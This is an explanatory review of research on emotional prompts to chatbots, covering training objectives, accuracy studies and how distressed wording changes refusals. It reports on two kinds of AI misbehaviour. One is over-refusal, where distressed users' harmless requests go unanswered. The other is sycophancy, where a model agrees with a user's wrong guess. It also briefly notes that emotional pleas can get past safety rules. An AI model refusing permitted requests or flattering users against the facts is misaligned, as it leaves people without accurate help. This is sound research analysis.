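# Why language models respond to emotional prompts: training objectives, gaps in safety data, and how to tell the explanations apart

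## Emotional prompts, and how the models that receive them are trained

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. An emotional prompt is a request to one of these models with added wording that expresses or appeals to emotion but does not change the task. Some users report more careful answers after telling a chatbot that their career depends on the result, and others report that a desperate plea works where a plain request fails. In 2024 the AI researcher Nouha Dziri offered two explanations of why emotional wording can get past a model's rules, one concerning what training rewards and the other concerning what safety training covers.

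### One request, five ways

The question "Can I take ibuprofen and paracetamol on the same day?" is harmless and has a settled answer (for most adults yes, within the dose limits of each). It also concerns medicines, a subject models learn to treat carefully. Here are five versions of it.

| Version | Wording added to the question | What the wording adds besides emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | Nothing |
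| High personal stakes | "This is very important to my career." | Urgency, and a hint that the user works in health care |
| Encouragement | "Take pride in your work and give it your best." | An instruction to make an effort |
| Rudeness | "Just answer me, you useless machine." | A demand for a short, direct reply |
| Distress | "I'm terrified and I can't stop shaking." | Information about the user's condition, perhaps a symptom |

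Most of the difficulty is in the last column. A pharmacist who heard the distressed version would probably, and rightly, ask what the caller had already swallowed. If a model also replies differently to that version, the cause may be the fear or the shaking, and separating them would require another version that mentions the shaking calmly. The versions also differ in whose emotion is at issue. Distress and rudeness express the user's state, whereas encouragement addresses the model as a manager might address an employee.

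Researchers try to hold the task fixed while the emotion varies. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, had GPT-4o write one sentence for each of six emotions, told it not to change the question's numbers, scope, difficulty or facts, and placed the sentence before the question. They also varied the strength of the emotion, from "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid". Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, put a first-person statement of distress before otherwise unchanged requests. They used six families of expression with eight templates each, and asked human annotators and GPT-4o to check a sample for any change in the aim or risk of the request. These precautions protect the task, but they cannot stop the added sentence from telling the model something about the user, such as that they are afraid.

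### Where the idea came from

People were joking about being polite to chatbots within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* quotes a December 2022 post saying that anyone who omits "please" and "thank you" has never seen a science fiction film. It also reports an informal poll by Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, in which nearly half of the respondents said they were often polite to the chatbot and about 16 percent said they just gave orders. Microsoft has advised users to begin prompts with "please". Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* describes a November 2023 test by a programmer known as Thebes. She asked ChatGPT for the code of a simple neural network and added, in different versions, that she would not tip, that she would tip $20 for a perfect solution, or that she would tip $200. Fortune's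 *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (2025) covered a later study of rudeness.

Little of this isolates emotion. A tip is an incentive. "Please" signals that a request follows, which is why Nathan Bos of Johns Hopkins University recommends it in the Scientific American article. "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", a well-known phrase from a Google DeepMind paper, sounds soothing but also prescribes a method.

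Research on emotional prompts largely starts from *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), in which Li, Wang and colleagues coined the name EmotionPrompt. They wrote eleven short additions to go after an ordinary prompt, drawing on three bodies of work on human motivation. The sentence about the user's career comes from research on self-monitoring, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to the social situation and to how others react. Lines such as "Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence" come from social cognitive theory, which holds that people who believe in their own abilities try harder and persist longer. Li and colleagues connected phrases like "Are you sure?" with work on emotion regulation, which holds that people cope better when they can reappraise a difficulty.

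Reasoning from people to models relies on an analogy, and the eleven phrases vary in content. One contains no emotional language and is only a request for a confidence score between 0 and 1. Another is a suggestion to take a second look at the answer. The longest combines an appeal to the user's career with requests for a confidence score and the main reasons behind the answer. If these phrases improve a reply, the improvement may come from the checking and explaining they call for.

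### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of mostly human writing. The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI has published the data and code for every stage of their training. Their pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

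This stage produces a base model, which continues text but has no settled habit of answering it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and supplies George W. Bush, then continues through the governor of Florida, an executive order and the conventions of the Gregorian calendar. Given the ibuprofen question, such a model might produce an answer or more questions like those on a health forum. Given the distressed version, it is likely to produce reassurance or advice to call a doctor, because pages containing frightened posts tend to continue that way. No rule about medicines or frightened people is involved at this stage.

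Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token objective but uses example conversations in which a good reply follows each request. After this stage, the model answers the ibuprofen question and stops when the answer is complete.

Preference training comes next, and emotional tone matters a good deal in it. Suppose that the model produces two replies to the distressed version. One reads "Yes, within the dose limits of each." The other gives the same information after acknowledging the fear, and adds when to seek help. A judge, human or AI, picks the better one, and many thousands of such choices go into a reward model, which learns to give any reply a score. In the standard design that Lambert sets out, the scores $r$ of two replies $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ determine the probability that a judge prefers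 the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. If the warm reply scores 2 and the curt one scores 1, the formula gives the warm reply a 73 percent chance of winning. Lambert uses a similar pair of replies, written to a user panicking about a presentation, to illustrate what preference training contributes. One reply tells the user to stop overthinking it, while the other sympathises and offers a plan for the evening. He also stresses that the score is at best a proxy. It measures what judges tended to pick, which only partly overlaps with what is true or useful.

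The model then produces replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of replies that score well. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point, which engineers call the reference model. The ideal outcome has a compact form:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference model gave to the reply, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows with its score. With $\beta = 1$, the warm reply's one-point advantage multiplies its probability relative to the curt reply by about 2.7. Real training only approximates this, but the formula is useful because both the old probability and the score depend on the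 prompt $x$. Emotional words in a prompt can change the probabilities left by earlier training and also which replies earn a high score.

Some developers don't use a separate reward model. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model directly from pairs of better and worse replies. In some of these pairs, a large model's reply was counted as better than a much smaller model's reply without anyone comparing the two.

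Safety training teaches a model which requests to refuse and how to refuse them. Developers often mix safety examples into the stages just described rather than giving them a separate stage. In the instruction-following version of Olmo 3, three safety datasets supply 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (about 5 percent) and 26,671 of the 259,922 prompts for preference training (about 10 percent). The other prompts cover chat, mathematics, coding, science and other skills.

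These examples have to teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for help in poisoning someone with paracetamol shares most of its vocabulary with the harmless question above, so a model that learned only to refuse would soon refuse both. The recipe in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on safety training in many languages, therefore includes both harmful and harmless prompts. A model writes three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each harmless one, and a special instruction makes it write one refusal as well. A trainer can then favour the refusal for harmful prompts and an answer for harmless ones. The recipe also mixes in ordinary instructions, because the safety data alone would pair short task requests almost entirely with refusals, and a model could learn to treat short requests as harmful. Over-refusal occurs when a model gets the distinction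 wrong and gives no substantive answer to a harmless request.

### What it means for a prompt to work

At no stage does a model acquire a single fixed reply to a prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the prompt and everything written so far:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

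An emotional prompt works when the added words make the model more likely to give a certain kind of reply. This does not require the model to feel anything or to have made a decision about the user.

Miao and colleagues measure one such shift directly. They fix two equally large sets of tokens, one typical of how refusals begin and one typical of how compliant replies begin, and compute

$$M(x) = \log \sum_{t \in \text{refusal}} e^{g_t(x)} - \log \sum_{t \in \text{compliance}} e^{g_t(x)}$$

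where $g_t(x)$ is the raw score that the model gives to token $t$ as the first token of its reply. Since a token's probability is proportional to $e^{g_t(x)}$, $M$ is simply the logarithm of the odds of a refusing start against a compliant one. An increase of 0.7 roughly doubles those odds. If refusing starts had one chance in twenty against compliant ones, they would now have about one in ten, and most replies would still begin helpfully.

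A real shift can therefore be hard to see in the output, especially when the model always picks the most probable token, as in Zhao and colleagues' study, because the text then changes only if a different token becomes the most probable. The first token can also be a poor guide to the rest of the reply. Miao and colleagues give the example of a model that reassures a distressed user but never answers the question, so they also judge complete replies and count the harmless requests that receive no substantive answer.

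### Accuracy, refusal and agreement

Claims about emotional prompts often conflate effects on accuracy, refusal and agreement. Accuracy is whether the reply matches a known correct answer. Refusal is whether the model withholds substantive help, and emotional wording may lead it to help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Agreement is how readily the model endorses what the user already believes or wants to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. If a user adds "I'm certain these two are dangerous together, please tell me I'm right" and the model gives in, its agreement has changed, whatever it would have told a neutral user. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model* (Patel and Liang, 2026) scores accuracy and sycophancy separately for prompts that convey joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity.

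There is no strong reason to expect the changes in accuracy, refusals and agreement to share one cause, because they depend on different parts of training. Most of what a model knows about ibuprofen comes from pretraining, so emotional wording could change accuracy because it resembles the text that surrounds good or bad answers in human writing. Refusals depend heavily on the examples in safety training. Agreement has an obvious source in preference training, and Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce it by giving too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. These are tendencies, and a single cause might contribute to more than one effect, but an experiment that establishes the cause of one effect does not establish the cause of another.

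Different effects can also look the same in the data. On a test with an answer key, a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a prompt that makes a model more cautious will appear to make it less accurate. A prompt that states the user's guess will also appear to make the model less accurate if the guess is wrong and the model agrees with it.

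## Whether emotional wording changes accuracy, and whether emotion is the cause

Accuracy is the easiest of the three effects to measure and has drawn the boldest claims. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that emotional phrases improved performance by 8 percent on one collection of tasks and by 115 percent on another. Later studies have mostly found changes of a point or two, in either direction.

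### The gains reported in 2023

Li and colleagues tested Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, Llama 2, BLOOM, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 24 fairly simple tasks from Instruction Induction and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench. They scored Instruction Induction by percentage correct and BIG-Bench on a scale where 0 stands for random guessing and 100 for a human expert. They compared each original prompt, written by people or generated automatically, with the same prompt followed by one of their eleven phrases. On Instruction Induction, they also tried adding five worked examples. The scores below are averages over the six models, and the last column is calculated from them.

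| Tasks and prompts | Original prompt | Average of 11 phrases | Best phrase | Relative gain, best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human prompts | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 7.0% |
| Instruction Induction, automatic prompts | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 7.4% |
| Instruction Induction, human prompts with examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 9.2% |
| Instruction Induction, automatic prompts with examples | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 8.4% |
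| BIG-Bench, human prompts | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 17% |
| BIG-Bench, automatic prompts | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 213% |

Both headline figures are relative gains, and both match the best-phrase results, which average 8.0 percent across the four Instruction Induction figures and 115 percent across the two for BIG-Bench. In absolute terms, the first is a gain of about four points out of 100. The second comes almost entirely from the bottom row, where a rise of five points on a hundred-point scale is a 213 percent gain because the models started barely above guessing.

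Users do not know in advance which of the eleven phrases will suit their task, so the average across phrases is the more useful figure. With human prompts and no examples, the average phrase added a third of a point. Three models improved and three got worse, including GPT-4, which fell from 80.75 to 78.96. With human prompts and worked examples, the average phrase raised the scores of all six models, by two points overall. Even if that gain is real, the experiment cannot show that emotion caused it, because the only unemotional addition in the comparison was "Let's think step by step", which prescribes a method.

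The paper's third headline figure, an average improvement of 10.9 percent, comes from 106 people who rated GPT-4's replies to 30 open questions for overall quality, truthfulness and responsibility. It does not measure accuracy in this sense. Li and colleagues noted that the ratings varied a great deal from person to person.

### How much luck there is in a best phrase

Choosing the best of several phrases after seeing the results produces an apparent gain even if none of the phrases does anything. Suppose that a model would get a proportion $p$ of all possible questions right. On any particular set of $n$ questions its score will miss that figure by some amount, and the typical size of the miss is the standard error:

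$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 500 questions and a true accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error is 2.05 points. If a researcher tries eleven phrases that have no effect on accuracy, and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring phrase will on average score 1.59 standard errors above the true accuracy, so it will seem to beat the original prompt by a little over 3 points.

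Real errors are not independent, because every phrase meets the same questions, and an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts, the expected gain from picking the best of eleven is

$$1.59 \times \mathrm{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

A correlation of 0.75 halves the gain, from about 3.2 points to about 1.6. In the first row of the table, the best phrase beats the average phrase by 3.26 points. That row uses a different number of questions from the example, so the similarity to 3.2 is weak evidence, but luck could still explain much of the gap. Li and colleagues also seem to have picked the best phrase separately for each task, which would increase the effect of luck.

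Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, 2024) objected to the same selection step and ran a replication without it. They hand-picked 750 error-free questions from five reasoning benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and added a randomly chosen emotional phrase to each. Accuracy across six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, rose by 1 percent. The p-value was 0.74, meaning that if the phrases had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear about three times in four. The largest gain for a single model on a single benchmark was 8.7 points, which was not statistically significant with 150 questions per benchmark.

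Vaugrante and colleagues also found no overall benefit from "Let's think step by step", although that phrase had produced large gains in earlier models. They suspect that newer models reason step by step without being told to. Their replication is therefore good evidence about models from 2024 but weaker evidence about those from 2023.

An earlier experiment shows the effect of picking the best of many more prompts. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) built 60 opening messages from snippets such as "You are highly intelligent", "This will be fun!" and "I really need your help!" When asked to reason step by step through 100 school mathematics problems, Llama 2 70B solved 63 with no opening message, 66 on average across the 60 messages, and 70 with the best one. The best score was 2.1 standard deviations above the average, slightly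 below the 2.3 or so typical for the highest of 60 random draws. On a different 100 problems, the same message scored 39. Luck alone can hardly explain such a large drop, and the second set may have been harder, but a phrase chosen on one set of questions clearly needs testing on another. Across models and settings, Battle and Gollapudi concluded that "the only real trend may be no trend".

### Two questions out of fifty

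The study behind the 2025 headlines about being mean to ChatGPT was small. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, history and science. They prepared five versions of each, with openings ranging from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered every version ten times. Its average accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8 percent for the very polite versions to 82.2 for the neutral ones and 84.8 for the very rude ones.

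A four-point gap on 50 questions is a difference of two questions. The paper still reports a p-value that rounds to zero, because its test compared ten runs over the same 50 questions. Such a test can show that GPT-4o would probably repeat the gap on those questions, but not that the gap would appear on others. For generalizing to other questions, the sample size is 50, and each score has a standard error of 5.4 points. If tone changes the outcome of only two questions, and both changes favour rudeness, the evidence is about as strong as two coin tosses landing the same way, which happens half the time.

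The gap almost disappeared even on the original questions. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, a longer follow-up with the same main title, reran the 50 questions on GPT-4o in February 2026. This time the very polite prompts scored 82.2 percent and the very rude ones 82.6, with neutral prompts lowest at 80.4. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, but then the advice to be rude would have held for only months.

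### Six emotions on six benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues ran a much larger test, mainly on Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their six benchmarks cover school mathematics, medical examinations, reading comprehension, common sense, mixed reasoning puzzles and social situations. For most combinations of model, benchmark and emotion, adding the emotional sentence changed accuracy only slightly, and no emotion improved it consistently.

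We can compare their detailed figures for GSM8K, a benchmark with 1,319 school math test problems, with the variation expected by chance. At 95 percent accuracy, the standard error of a score is 0.6 points, and that of the difference between two independent scores is about 0.85. On this benchmark they also tested a fourth model, GPT-OSS, and a version with the question paraphrased. Each range below runs from the lowest score among the six emotions to the highest.

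| Model | No emotion | Emotional sentence before the question | Paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.97 | 94.62 to 95.42 | 88.36 to 93.47 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67 | 92.87 to 94.90 | 86.96 to 92.19 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 95.00 | 94.62 to 95.12 | 87.18 to 93.32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.93 | 93.74 to 94.15 | 86.66 to 92.65 |

For three of the models, adding an emotional sentence before the question always changed the score by less than half a point, which is well within noise. GPT-OSS lost 1.8 points (24 problems, or about two standard errors) when the sentence expressed anger, but one result of that size is unsurprising among 24 comparisons.

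The results for GPT-OSS look more persuasive. Zhao and colleagues also placed the emotional sentence in the middle and at the end of the question, and 17 of the 18 combinations of emotion and position scored below the model's baseline. But all 18 comparisons use the same baseline, so if GPT-OSS happened to do unusually well on the original wording, every emotional version would look harmful even if emotion had no effect. The emotional sentences may have lowered accuracy by just under a point, and testing a few more neutral wordings would have helped to show whether they did.

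Accuracy depended little on how strong the emotion was or who wrote the sentence. On medical questions, stronger wording lowered accuracy slightly at most, and for some models accuracy stayed flat or recovered at higher intensities. Qwen3-14B scored about as well with emotional sentences written by four graduate students as with GPT-4o's. That comparison used only 219 questions, so a difference of a few points could have gone undetected.

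Social reasoning was the exception. Scores varied more there, although an emotion that helped one model could hurt another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that emotional context matters more when a task already concerns people's intentions and feelings. A more mundane possibility is that the emotional wording changed the question, despite the precautions against this. For example, if a question asks how somebody will feel after an argument, a model may treat "I feel like crying over this mess" as part of the story.

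Zhao and colleagues then tested whether choosing a different emotion for each question would help. They recorded whether a model answered each training question correctly under each of the six emotions, and used the results to train a small network, EmotionRL, to pick an emotion based on a numerical summary of the question's meaning. Training questions that the model got right under all six emotions, or wrong under all six, provided no evidence for choosing one emotion over another. On new questions from all five benchmarks they tested, the model was at least as accurate with the network's choices as it was on average with a single fixed emotion.

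The network was tested on new questions, so the best-of-eleven illusion does not explain this gain. But the gain is still weak evidence that emotion matters. Almost any six rewordings of a prompt will lead a model to get slightly different questions right, and a network could learn to choose among six unemotional openings in the same way. Zhao and colleagues did not include that control. They also mainly compared the network with the average emotion, which is easier to beat than the best single emotion.

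Patel and Liang reported slightly better results for positive emotions. Encouragement written by people raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 91 to 93 percent, the largest change in their study, while anger lowered accuracy by about a tenth of a percent. However, their baseline scores, measured without emotional wording, ranged from 89 to 93 percent across the comparisons, which is more than any emotion changed them, and they ran no significance tests. Some of their questions also include a wrong guess by the user, such as "I think the answer is Nitrogen, but I'm really not sure", so a change in score could reflect a change in how readily the model agrees with the user.

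### Instructions, length and ordinary sensitivity to wording

When an emotional phrase changes a score, the emotion may not be the cause. Li and colleagues found that the best phrase on BIG-Bench was their longest, which also asked for a confidence score and reasons. The plain appeal to the user's career worked best on Instruction Induction but did poorly on BIG-Bench.

Their results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, are a clearer case. With the phrase "Are you sure that's your final answer? It might be worth taking another look," Vicuna's replies were rated 100 percent truthful but 0 percent informative, compared with 77 and 32 percent for the original prompt. A model can avoid every falsehood by giving no information, so a high truthfulness score alone doesn't show that its answers are useful. Other phrases had a similar effect on Vicuna, and across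 all eleven its informative replies fell to 5 percent. Vaugrante and colleagues left "Are you sure?" out of their replication because models tended to reply to it instead of solving the task.

Threats can derail a reply in the same way. *Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested threats and offers of money on 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. Neither meaningfully improved performance, according to Aktagon's summary of the work, *Do Threats and Tips Actually Improve AI Performance?* (2026). One threat, an email about shutting the model down, lowered accuracy on the engineering questions by 11.6 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 27.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, because the models responded to the email rather than the question. These drops are very large, but they do not show that fear, or anything like it, made the models worse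 at engineering.

Prompt length is another difficulty. In both papers titled *Mind Your Tone*, the neutral version had no added opening, so every comparison with it mixed the effect of tone with the effect of extra text. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, corrected this by giving all seven tones openings of 18 to 25 words, but these openings still carried different instructions. The rude one told the model not to "give any extra text" and to answer immediately, while the polite one asked it to evaluate the question carefully. Three of the four models wrote their shortest replies after the rude opening, as would be expected from an instruction to be brief, whatever its tone.

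Finally, models react to many kinds of changes in wording. Kumar and Dobariya cite research in which minor differences in format and phrasing shifted accuracy by as much as 76 points on some benchmarks. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness sometimes raised a model's performance and sometimes lowered it. In the last column of the GSM8K table, paraphrasing the question lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points, far more than adding an emotional sentence to the original did.

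The paraphrase result is suggestive but not a clean control, because Zhao and colleagues made a separate paraphrase for each emotion, so emotion and rewording changed together. Every model did worst on the surprise paraphrases, losing 6.6 to 7.8 points. Since four different models lost about the same amount on the same rewritten questions, the rewriting most likely damaged some of the questions, perhaps by dropping a number or blurring a condition. A better control would be to reword each question without emotion and have someone check that the answer had not changed.

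### A scrambled message

One experiment separates a message's words from their meaning, and its content from its manner of address. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, 50 tasks that required a command-line tool, but the tool was broken and always returned an error. After the model had tried at least five times and its predictions had become markedly less certain, the researchers inserted a message and recorded whether the model gave up.

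The main message was kind and personal. It told the model that the failure was not its fault and added "You can stop if you want, or try something different". A scrambled version contained the same words in random order. Two technical messages, one written as a system notice and the other in the first person, mentioned a possible permissions problem and suggested another approach. The last version reworded the kind message as a system notice. Each of the 50 tasks ran under every condition.

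| Message | Share of tasks abandoned | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 33.2 |
| Technical, system notice | 8% | 33.4 |
| Technical, first person | 12% | 32.7 |
| Reassuring, system notice | 14% | 31.0 |
| Reassuring, first person | 36% | 26.7 |
| Reassuring, first person, scrambled | 8% | 33.3 |

The scrambled message had no effect, so the length of the interruption and the presence of its words can't explain the 36 percent. The words had to be in an order that made sense. Reassurance and the first person each had a small effect alone and a much larger one together. However, the evidence that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects is weak, because the difference was significant for the number of attempts (p = 0.046) but not for abandonment (p = 0.107).

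The design cannot show that reassurance caused the difference. The first-person message gave direct permission to stop, whereas the system notice stated that "the option to stop is available". Santana and Vico concede that the more direct permission may explain part of the difference. The technical messages gave no permission. A third technical message that ended with "You can stop if you want" would have been useful.

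The outcome is not accuracy either, but how many times the model tries a tool that can never work. Giving up after 27 attempts is arguably better than giving up after 33. In the 2023 study, Li and colleagues argued that emotional phrases work partly because positive words such as "confidence" and "success" contribute heavily to a model's output, based on a measure of each word's influence inside Flan-T5. Santana and Vico instead measured how much attention the model paid to the inserted message. The scrambled version received the most attention but had no effect on the outcome. This suggests that the weight a model gives to certain words internally is only weak evidence that those words improve its answers.

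### The effects that still need a cause

The larger and better-controlled studies find no general improvement in accuracy from emotional wording. The results that need explaining are losses in accuracy, mostly in small models and under extreme wording. The clearest cases come from the second part of Dobariya and Kumar's follow-up, which added flattery and threats to the original five tones. It used 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

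| Model | Neutral | Flattering | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 60.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally accurate under every tone, but two other models had losses that chance does not explain. GPT-5-nano lost 11 points, or about 63 questions, when the prompt threatened it. Even if the threat had randomly changed the outcome of a third of all the questions, a net loss of 63 would be more than four standard errors from zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite lost 10 points under flattery, and for this model Dobariya and Kumar used a test that compares individual questions, which avoids the flaw in their first study.

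The researchers speculate that tone steers a model into different modes of reasoning. GPT-5-nano, for instance, might treat a threat as a possible attempt to make it break its rules, and focus on that instead of the question. Some of the loss in accuracy could also come from refusals, which their scoring does not separate from mistakes.

Most of the loss in accuracy disappeared in the experiment with openings of similar length. Kumar and Dobariya gave the same four models 570 MMLU questions again, this time with an instruction to show their reasoning step by step. The gap between GPT-5-nano's best and worst tones shrank from 11.1 points to 0.8, and the model was now slightly more accurate with threats than with neutral wording. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the gap shrank from 12.5 points to 3.0. Since the openings and the instruction to reason both changed, either could be responsible. The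 threats, for example, went from "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you" to a warning that the model's "environment will be wiped". The earlier threats and flattery may have been more distracting, or written reasoning may keep a model focused on the question.

Flash Lite's remaining 3-point gap is between the neutral opening and the rude one. The model got 25 questions right after the neutral opening and wrong after the rude one, and the totals imply that it did the reverse on 8. A split this uneven would arise by chance about once in 200 times, although this was the widest gap among 21 possible pairs of tones. In about 20 of the 25 cases, the model took a shortcut to a plausible wrong option, whereas after the neutral opening it tended to check the options again before answering. The rude opening's order to answer immediately could cause this even if the rudeness had no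 effect. But the same opening gave GPT-4o its highest accuracy, and Flash Lite's replies to it were longer on average than its replies to the neutral one, so haste doesn't fully explain the gap.

Rude wording has also lowered accuracy somewhat in other models. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compares very friendly, neutral and very rude wording on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. According to Dobariya and Kumar's summary, very rude wording lowered the GPT and Llama models' accuracy in some humanities subjects and made little difference to Gemini's.

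An average effect near zero can also hide many changes in individual answers. Meincke and colleagues found that accuracy on a single question can change dramatically from one prompt to another, and that there is no reliable way to predict which questions will benefit. Any explanation of emotional prompts has to allow for this background instability, since a phrase can change one user's answer without making the model better or worse in general.

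Emotional wording may affect open-ended writing more than multiple-choice answers. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, asked participants to have GPT-4o draft a public statement for a toy company facing health complaints, and then to request improvements twice while expressing praise, anger, blame or no emotion. Four raters who did not know the condition or the hypotheses scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The average scores were 3.70 for praise, 3.53 for anger, 3.32 for blame and 2.84 for a neutral tone, and praise and anger differed significantly from neutral. Differences in message and reply length did not explain the result.

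These differences are at most 0.86 points on a five-point scale, and they measure how much a draft improved, not whether it was correct. The comparisons between conditions appear to treat 268 ratings as independent although only 131 people took part, which would make the p-values too small. Participants also wrote their own messages, so someone told to be angry about a draft may have named more of its faults than someone told to stay neutral, which would have given GPT-4o better instructions.

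## How emotional wording changes what models refuse

Dziri's explanations concern cases where a model helps with an emotional plea but would refuse the same request worded plainly. Earlier studies reviewed by Miao and colleagues found that stressful framing can make models comply with more harmful requests, and *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) found that the emotion in a speaker's voice changes how often models give unsafe replies. But in the most detailed experiment so far, distressed wording made models more likely to refuse or sidestep harmless requests.

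### Calm and distressed versions of the same request

Miao and colleagues drew 512 requests from four safety benchmarks, half of them harmful and half harmless. Many of the harmless ones only sound dangerous, such as a request for a story whose main character uses heroin. The distressed version of each request began with a line such as "My thoughts are racing. I feel deeply distressed." The comparison version began with a line such as "My thoughts are calm. I feel balanced." Both versions therefore contain a similar amount of extra text about the user, which avoids a weakness of the tone studies. But every version had an opening, so the results would look the same whether distressed openings made refusals more common or calm openings made them rarer.

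The researchers used half of the requests to develop their measurements and the other half to test Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Outcome | Calm opening | Distressed opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless requests refused | 22 of 128 | 25 of 128 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests answered | 0 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmless requests refused | 8 of 128 | 27 of 128 |
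| Qwen3-8B | Harmful requests answered | 0 of 128 | 1 of 128 |

These counts are calculated from the paper's percentages for each benchmark. Its headline figures for harmless requests, which rise from 18.23 to 21.35 percent for Llama and from 5.73 to 22.92 percent for Qwen, are averages over three benchmarks of unequal size.

Llama's refusal count changed by three requests, which is compatible with no effect. Even if no other replies changed, all three would change in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. Qwen refused 8 requests after a calm opening and 27 after a distressed one, a difference too large for chance. Even on the least favourable assumption, that none of the 8 were among the 27, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about once in 500 times.

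Expressing distress almost never got either model to comply with a harmful request. However, both models refused essentially all of these requests even without the distress, so it could have weakened their refusals somewhat without changing any reply.

### Apologies that are not refusals

The Qwen result has a measurement problem. Miao and colleagues count unanswered harmless requests with a rule that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" near the start of a reply. The rule can count a reply as a refusal when the model writes "I'm sorry you're going through this" and then answers in full, and it usually misses replies that offer sympathy but don't answer the question. Both kinds of reply are presumably more common when the user is distressed.

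The researchers also sorted the replies to harmless requests that expressed distress into four categories. For another test, they had Qwen3-8B rewrite the requests to express distress throughout, and kept the 124 harmless ones that passed a check.

| Reply to a distressed harmless request | Llama, separate opening | Llama, woven in | Qwen, separate opening | Qwen, woven in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
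| Direct answer | 68 | 56 | 49 | 8 |
| Sympathetic answer | 30 | 27 | 61 | 78 |
| Sympathy without an answer | 5 | 34 | 10 | 36 |
| Explicit refusal | 25 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 128 | 124 | 128 | 124 |

With a separate opening, the phrase rule counted 27 refusals, but Qwen left only 18 requests unanswered, so at least nine of the counted refusals were answers. The researchers did not sort the replies to the calm versions in this way. If the count of 8 is about right for those, unanswered requests rose from about 8 to 18, which is still a large increase but much less certain.

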